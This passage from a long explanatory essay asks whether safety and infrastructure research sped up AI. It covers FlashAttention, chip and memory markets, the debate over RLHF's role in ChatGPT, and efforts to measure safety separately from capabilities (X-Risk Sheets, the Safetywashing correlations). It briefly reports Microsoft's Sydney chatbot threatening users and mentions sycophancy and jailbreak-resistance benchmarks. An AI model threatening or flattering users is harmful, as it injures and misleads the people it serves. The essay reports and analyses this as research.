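*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed again by dividing the work better within the chip, going from 25–40% of the A100's theoretical maximum to 50–73%. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the algorithm for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of the exponentials in softmax, so the exponentials had become a bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* spread them over other parts of the chip and reached 71% of the chip's maximum, up to 1.3 times the speed of Nvidia's own library. At 71%, further tuning of the same calculation can gain at most a factor of 1.4. Larger gains require a different calculation, for example one with less precise numbers.

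### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay describes a different effect of tools. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades because CPUs ran them badly. They were also awkward to write in LISP and Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules and were the languages most AI researchers used until the mid-1990s.

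Once GPUs became standard, they helped neural networks advance and put ideas that ran poorly on them at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from unfamiliar angles, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs, because they relied on operations that the chips' designers hadn't planned for. The transformer did well partly because most of its work consists of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

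So better GPUs and frameworks speed up whatever already runs well on them and may slow down everything else. In generative AI, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text. Whether this brings AGI closer depends on whether the favoured approach can reach it. Hooker suspected in 2020 that it might not, and pointed to the rising cost of small improvements. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), developers have increased the compute behind leading language models about 10,000-fold, and the models have kept improving. That is evidence that the hardware lottery has so far mostly sped up AI progress, though, as Hooker acknowledges, no one can tell what a different kind of chip would have made possible.

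*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can in turn shape hardware, because software written for a new type of chip creates a market for it. Attention may have influenced Nvidia's chips in a similar way. Calculating exponentials was a bottleneck for attention on the B200, and its successor, the B300, calculates them twice as fast, although Nvidia could have had other reasons for the change.

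### Copying software and buying chips

Zadouri and colleagues released their code in March 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and others soon built on it. Hao AI Lab, a university group, released a version that uses 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell multiplies much faster than the usual 16-bit ones. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) improved on that version and reached up to 2.13 times the 16-bit speed. *FLAMIA* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, extended the lab's code to support training. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) kept 16-bit numbers and improved speed by an average of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, although one of the operations that language models use became 1.5% slower.

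Most people don't need to know this work exists to benefit from it. PyTorch added FlashAttention to its built-in attention function in 2023, so users got the faster version by updating. The main limit is that kernels go out of date. Zadouri and colleagues explain that some instructions in code for the previous generation of Nvidia chips won't run on Blackwell, so somebody has to rewrite the code.

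Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a framework, but in the long run other buyers help AI by sharing the fixed costs. Hooker puts the cost of designing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, and cites an estimate of $7 billion for a factory in 2017. More customers make that spending easier to justify. In the short run, though, factories can't make many more chips than they already do, so other buyers compete with AI developers for the supply.

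How much memory AI companies lose in the short run depends on which buyers cut their orders when prices rise. Suppose memory output is fixed this year and a new games console needs 100 units. The price rises until other buyers have cut their orders by 100 units in total. If phone and PC makers cut nine times as much as AI companies do, AI companies lose ten units and the others lose 90.

### Who pays for chips in 2026?

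Games no longer pay for much of Nvidia's chip development. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A year earlier, gaming and consumer PC products brought in $4.3 billion of $57 billion, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* reports. AI customers could now pay for new designs on their own. Nvidia also designs its data-centre chips for AI, so speeding up AI is now their purpose rather than the side effect it was in 2009.

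AI and other buyers compete most directly for memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked layers and takes up a lot of factory capacity. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that manufacturers give up about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of high-bandwidth memory they make. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments had risen only about 4%. That implies that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier and that this increase brought very little extra supply.

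The memory shortage has hurt other buyers. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes a fall of nearly a fifth in shipments of the main processors for phones. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) links a steep rise in the price gamers pay for graphics cards to the same shortage. Sharma reports that memory makers serve AI customers first, partly because those customers are less sensitive to price.

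So the short-run effect dominates at present, but mostly in reverse, with AI buyers taking chips from everyone else. A company that buys memory for phones this year probably slows AI down very slightly. It also contributes little to future factories compared with what AI buyers are paying. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It attributed most of the increase to multiyear memory contracts.

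This could change. Dawn's *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices* quotes an analyst who blames the shortage partly on memory makers, which cut back on expansion after an earlier price collapse. It also reports that Samsung plans a new plant. If AI spending falls after such plants open, phone makers will get cheap memory from factories that AI spending helped pay for.

None of this applies to people who make chips better or more plentiful. If an engineer raises a memory factory's output with phones in mind, AI customers still get most of the benefit when the factory supplies them first. A better chip design is also more like software, because a company can use it in every chip it makes.

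### How fast are chips and software improving?

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell chips. These figures use the maximum speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, but real speeds depend heavily on software such as FlashAttention.

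Maximum speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* accounts for both and reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition between sellers all contribute. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49, the other causes account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. This split is rough because chip prices and the price of using a model don't change in exact proportion, and it doesn't separate faster code from better algorithms.

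According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 1% every four days. A lasting 1% speed-up in software that every developer uses is therefore equivalent to about four days of that growth. If a model spends a fifth of its time on attention, the 7.3% improvement by Stashuk and colleagues makes the whole model about 1.4% faster, which is equivalent to five or six days of growth. This assumes that everyone adopts the improvement and that nobody else would have made it soon afterwards. The second assumption is doubtful, since at least three groups published improvements to FlashAttention-4 within nine months of its release.

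## Did research on human feedback speed up AI by making ChatGPT possible?

The transformer and FlashAttention let developers get more out of the same chips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have sped up AI less directly, by helping to turn a language model into ChatGPT, a product that drew money, competitors and new staff into the field. People argue about this case more than any other because several researchers who developed RLHF were trying to make AI safer.

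### How RLHF works

After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If a user types a question, it may add three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF changes this by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI followed these steps for InstructGPT, a 2022 model built to follow instructions:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
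2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and contractors rank them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r. Its designers assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

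P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%, and with two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no person has read.

A language model that only tried to maximise r would soon find strange answers that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. So the developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, and maximise

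r(answer) − β log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had spent on pre-training GPT-3. RLHF mostly makes a model's existing abilities easier to use. If it sped up AI in those years, it probably did so mainly through the reactions of users and investors.

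### From a safety project to ChatGPT

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

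Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says he meant his work on RLHF as a first step. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it on their evaluations. He expected problems when systems did things people couldn't evaluate, and he wanted to work on fixes, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the simple version was impractical because human judgements were too expensive. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

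An attempt to apply RLHF to LSTM language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team that got RLHF working on newer language models in 2019. The team refined the method in a follow-up paper until it seemed ready for production, and some of its members then applied it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

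ChatGPT also had a more direct ancestor in WebGPT, a project of John Schulman's that let a model browse the internet. According to *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, Schulman argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project for safety reasons. WebGPT already used RLHF and answered questions in a simple exchange with the user. One team member described ChatGPT to the history's author as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

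### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF research about two months later. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it as it became more important. He also thought that avoiding RLHF research would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

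Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, strongly disagreed with the claim about profits. In the comments, he estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that 2–5% more total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to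 four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka's own estimate of the speedup was 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, so each dollar would matter perhaps three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

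Neither of them showed a full calculation, but a rough one can test whether "weeks" is reasonable. If AI spending doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2–5% means that spending reaches each later level 1.5 to 3.7 weeks sooner. AGI would be sped up by less than that, because progress also needs people and time. If spending grows only 20% a year, the same increase brings each level forward by about 6 to 14 weeks, because the field would have taken longer to get there on its own. The estimates also depend on total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. If total investment was really $100 billion, $10 billion was a 10% increase and the estimates in weeks should be larger.

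These estimates are for ChatGPT, not RLHF. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which would make its share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks. Half of Christiano's estimate is half a week to two weeks, but he would have given RLHF much less than half the credit.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

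### How much of the success came from RLHF?

Habryka's case depended on RLHF being roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was wrong, because OpenAI had also replaced the underlying model. Before ChatGPT, developers could already pay to use several related models:

| Model | Underlying model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning, including on the model's own answers that people had rated highly |
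| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

Text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought it was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, so he doubted that RLHF explained the reaction to ChatGPT. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk with ordinary users and made it easy for them to try. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, and now they could see for themselves.

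People who had used the models disagreed about how much they improved after text-davinci-002. One commenter, who had worked with the models most days for about a year, thought the big improvement came with text-davinci-002 and found the gain from the next step much less clear. Another had tested text-davinci-002 in long dialogues and small Turing tests and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. These are impressions from a few users with different tasks. Someone who wants a piece of text and can pick the best of five attempts may hardly notice an improvement that matters a lot in conversation.

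The comparison also leaves out part of what RLHF research contributed. Text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, though without a reward model or the final reinforcement learning step, so the difference between 002 and 003 shows, at best, what that step added. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models.

The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence because OpenAI compared versions of the same model. Human raters preferred a version with supervised fine-tuning to plain GPT-3, and preferred the RLHF version to both. In the best-known result, they preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *What just happened?* cites this result against Christiano and describes the larger model as one with supervised fine-tuning. But the InstructGPT paper compares the smaller model with plain GPT-3, so the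 result combines the effects of demonstrations and RLHF. It shows that training on human judgements can matter more to users than a hundredfold increase in size, but not that supervised fine-tuning alone would have failed.

Average quality may also be the wrong measure, because a company that offers a free chatbot to the public has to worry about its worst answers. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work (work on making AI systems do what people want) speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. ChatGPT is one of his examples. He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

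In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had fine-tuned the chatbot without RLHF. Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so a strong underlying model was not enough to make a chatbot behave. But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those used RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Microsoft also kept the chatbot running, with limits on conversation length, so "unviable" was too strong.

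RLHF probably helped, more by preventing bad answers than by improving good ones. Christiano's claim that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect looks too confident. Habryka's claim that RLHF deserves most of the credit doesn't fit well with how much text-davinci-002 could already do.

### Would someone else have developed it?

Christiano thought his team had developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have developed it once it did. He thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, would probably have built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if people had warned him about its commercial effects. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

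Habryka's stronger evidence was that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system. He had overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of Sparrow's senior authors. So the examples of "someone else" mostly involve the same small group. *What just happened?* similarly complains that the people most likely to launch a chatbot if OpenAI didn't were also nominally motivated by safety, and that they too justified their work by saying someone else would do it.

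RLHF didn't attract billions of dollars while it stayed inside a laboratory. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant before ChatGPT and used it for research without releasing it. The investment followed OpenAI's decision to offer a chatbot to everyone for free. RLHF made that decision easier, but OpenAI could have done the research without launching the chatbot.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano said the best argument against the safety researchers was a different one, that they had helped train large language models in the first place. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, he justified this largely by saying it would help safety research, which needed models good enough to discuss human values with. If that was his main reason, the wish to do RLHF on stronger models may have sped up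 AI more than RLHF itself did. But this would be a poor example of a side effect, since the team set out to build a stronger model.

Christiano also conceded that some of the benefits had come later than he hoped. He had expected the more advanced methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to work on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He thought the best argument against the value of his early work was that researchers could have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked better at small scale.

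### Do small gains compound?

Three weeks after Christiano's post, the AI safety company Conjecture replied with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture doubted that RLHF was as inevitable as he thought. It argued that an obvious idea could easily go unused for years, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge and, before ChatGPT, they were under little market pressure. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known.

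Conjecture's main argument was that progress often looks exponential for a long time, so a small early gain can have large effects later and bring a dangerous AGI "significantly earlier". A graph showed two rising curves, one slightly ahead at first and far ahead later.

The graph is misleading because it draws attention to the vertical distance between the curves. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

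dC/dt = kC

If a discovery multiplies C by 1.1 today, C will be 10% higher at every later date than it would have been, and the absolute gap will keep widening. But C will reach any given threshold sooner by the same amount of time, ln(1.1)/k, however far away the threshold is. If C doubles every year, that is about 50 days.

A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind made this objection under the forum copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The commenter added that the graph's "small" increase would bring catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time left. A defender of the post answered that a discovery worth $2 billion of investment would be worth far more after ten years of compounding at 20% a year. It would grow to about $12.4 billion, but all other investment would have grown as well. If the total was $100 billion at the start, the extra $2 billion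 would put spending 40 days ahead of schedule in both the first year and the tenth.

If the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached, a one-off gain brings everything afterwards forward by exactly the time the field would have taken to reach the new level. This holds even if growth speeds up as AI improves, as in a hyperbolic model, which another commenter thought might change the result. In practice the head start may shrink, because building chip factories and training new researchers takes time however good AI looks. Christiano guessed in reply to Conjecture that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by about half a year.

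The head start keeps growing if an event raises the rate of progress. Suppose AGI is ten years away and capability doubles every year. A one-off gain of 5% brings AGI forward by less than four weeks, but a lasting 5% increase in the growth rate brings it forward by nearly 25 weeks. A training method used in one company's models is unlikely to raise the growth rate like this, but a product that leads several large companies to compete for years might.

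Conjecture also warned, fairly, that the contributions would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as small. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by three days, and the effects added, AGI would come ten months sooner. But Christiano counted himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, and few safety researchers can have had as much influence.

### What has happened since 2023?

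Investment has grown by far more than 2–5%. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales rose from under $4 billion in the last full quarter before ChatGPT to about $108 billion in the quarter to October 2026. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. It also cites a finding that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

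Nvidia's figures imply average growth of about 130% a year since ChatGPT, compared with about 30% in the year before it. That increase is what Habryka's side would predict, but ChatGPT may not have caused all of it. Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT started it about 15 weeks early and brought AGI forward by at most about that much. That upper limit is near the top of Habryka's original range and well above Christiano's.

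That calculation removes ChatGPT but keeps RLHF, which GPT-4 also used. Without the earlier research, GPT-4 would have been harder to control, and the boom might have been delayed until someone developed RLHF or got similar results from supervised training. Judging by text-davinci-002 and Sparrow, the delay would probably have been months rather than several years. AGI would have been delayed less than the boom, because models and chips would have kept improving in the meantime.

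Reinforcement learning has since become important to capabilities in a way that neither side discussed much in 2023. Developers use it to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 by trial and error. The reward often comes from checking a mathematical answer or running a program, so it doesn't require a model of human preferences. But the methods are still related to RLHF. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for RLHF, and DeepSeek's GRPO is a simplified version of PPO. When DeepSeek introduced GRPO, it also kept RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

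Schulman and colleagues had developed PPO for games and simulated robots, so safety research isn't responsible for the algorithm. But RLHF did give developers software for running reinforcement learning on large language models and several years of practice doing it. That probably made reasoning models arrive somewhat sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. Even without RLHF, someone would very likely have tried reinforcement learning on mathematics once language models could get some of the answers right, since DeepMind had already used it to master Go.

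## Can safety research avoid advancing capabilities?

People argued about the side effects of RLHF mostly after ChatGPT came out, when it was too late to undo them. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a test that safety researchers could use while still developing a method.

### Measuring the balance

A researcher first measures how much her method improves a safety metric, then how much it changes a proxy for general capabilities, such as a vision model's accuracy on ImageNet or an agent's score in Atari games. The method improves the balance between safety and capabilities only if safety rises by more than it would in an ordinary model with the same gain in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

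One example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs that are unlike a model's training data. A detector scores each input for strangeness. The usual metric is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so guessing gets 50%. A plot of this metric against ImageNet accuracy showed that more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies. A team could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more accurate classifier. But the plot also showed that detection can improve without a substantial rise in accuracy.

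Suppose ordinary models gain half a point of detection for every point of accuracy. If a new method adds four points of accuracy and two of detection, it has done nothing for the balance. If it adds one point of accuracy and three of detection, it beats the trend by 2.5 points. In general, the gain that counts is

Δs − bΔc

where Δs is the change in the safety metric, Δc is the change in capabilities, and b is the slope of the trend for ordinary models.

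The test covers only the model the researcher measures, and a method can affect other models quite differently. Adversarial training, for example, teaches an image classifier to resist small changes designed to fool it. It easily passes the test because it lowers accuracy on normal images and makes training take much more computation. But Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers found a way to use adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this a one-off gain with little room for more.

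They also answer the objection, which Christiano's experience with RLHF seems to support, that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. They reply that plenty of neglected problems don't need such models, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build them. Christiano's more advanced methods did turn out to need much larger models, but that is as much a reason to wait for those models as to build them.

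### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to attach to their papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Six of the sheet's 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how their work helps safety more than capabilities and describe one way it might speed up capabilities or bring on existential risks. They also tick boxes to show, for example, whether the work helps with reasoning, planning or efficiency.

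Some of the answers are frank. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which is about training models on feedback from people with different kinds of expertise, states a hope "to increase the capabilities of RLHF" and says that better reward models might hasten existential risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023) covers ways to read and control a model's internal states. On the balance between safety and capabilities, its sheet says only that "This work mainly improves transparency and control." The sheet also includes a less obvious risk, that companies and countries may race harder if people worry less about AI systems deceiving them.

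Hendrycks and Mazeika made a more concrete admission in the sheet they filled in for Jiminy Cricket, their earlier set of text adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 could generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box for efficiency and similar goals blank because other tools already gave similar speedups.

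*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) provides the clearest sign that anyone changed a paper: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." The team may have decided to do that before seeing the questionnaire.

The sheets probably constrained very little. Researchers grade their own work, none of the possible answers counts as a failure, and the template notes that individual answers aren't decisive. The RLHF paper could be published with a sheet acknowledging that the work might hasten existential risk. A sheet might have persuaded other researchers to abandon a project, but published papers wouldn't show this. The questions may still be useful to researchers who want to think through the risks of their work.

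### Which safety benchmarks track capabilities?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They tested which popular safety benchmarks make it easy to present gains in capabilities as gains in safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then combined the 12 scores into one capabilities score for each model:

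capabilities score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here the b's are the model's rescaled benchmark scores and the w's are weights. The team chose the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weights (with their squares adding up to one) that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. Unlike a plain average, this gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate strong models from weak ones. The single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the data, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on most of the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.

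Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models that had a usable estimate. Some of the results were:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
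|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Handles sentences that fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
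| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

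Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capabilities. They treat correlations below 40% as low. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the capabilities score is hardly a separate test.

The name of a research area doesn't reliably show which half a benchmark falls in. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. The team also tried AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading wording to GLUE, an ordinary language test. Its correlation with capabilities was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the GLUE tasks it was based on, so the added difficulty didn't make it a different kind of test.

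Companies have reported benchmarks of this kind as evidence of safety. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions, which a model may answer by guessing from a stereotype, and a second set in which the text supplies the answer. The correlation with general capabilities is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the second set, which mainly tests reading comprehension. The BBQ paper presents the second set as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported it among its safety results.

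### Calibration and accuracy

Ren and colleagues also tested part of the advice about truthfulness, that safety researchers should work on calibration and honesty instead of accuracy. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy depends on how calibration is measured. In language models, the root mean squared calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%.

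The difference is easiest to see in a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time. In a simple version, its Brier score, where lower is better, is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second falls as a model gets more accurate above 50%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.10.

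The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy may hardly change, but it is misleading for comparing different models. Ren and colleagues doubt that requiring researchers to hold the model fixed would solve this. They note that early research on image corruption used metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later researchers drifted to metrics that didn't.

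### What the correlations can't show

A correlation of 80% means that stronger models tend to do better on a benchmark, but not that improving the benchmark score makes a model stronger. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, whereas the test of the balance compares one model before and after a change. A new method could raise TruthfulQA scores by making a model more willing to admit ignorance, without teaching it anything. A project whose benchmark is uncorrelated with capabilities can also have a capabilities externality, as Jiminy Cricket did through its software.

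The correlations are better evidence on whether a safety problem will go away by itself. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses them this way and recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. If the correlations hold, this is good advice for avoiding wasted effort. But research that only duplicates what scale would achieve may not speed up AI at all.

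A commenter on that post noted that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have applied more safety research to them. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the strongly negative WMDP correlations could turn positive. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models the team chose. According to the post, TruthfulQA also tracked capabilities less closely among weaker models.

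Ren and colleagues classify QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, under scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they can't fully evaluate. Some experiments in this area also don't use the benchmark score that Ren and colleagues analysed. They may instead measure whether a person judges answers better with an AI system's help. A stronger model understands long texts better by itself, as expected, but this is little evidence about the person's judgement.

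Twenty-six models is also a small sample. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 30% would be compatible with a true value from about −10% to 60%, and a measured correlation of 80% with a true value from about 60% to 90%. The real uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same companies. The high correlations are still fairly reliable, but many of the low ones could be moderate.

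Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered this problem in benchmarks for AI agents. Among the first seven models they compared, those that were better at refusing harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

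They also found that one benchmark can give opposite impressions depending on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. The official score has a 76% correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly has a correlation of only 16%, though this was 85% among the first nine models. The official score is a poor measure of judgement, since a program that calls every record unsafe gets 0.69 out of 1 and beats five of the 21 models tested.

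None of these studies added up the benefits and dangers of a stronger model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A model can therefore improve on most safety benchmarks while becoming more dangerous overall.

### From interpretability to new architectures

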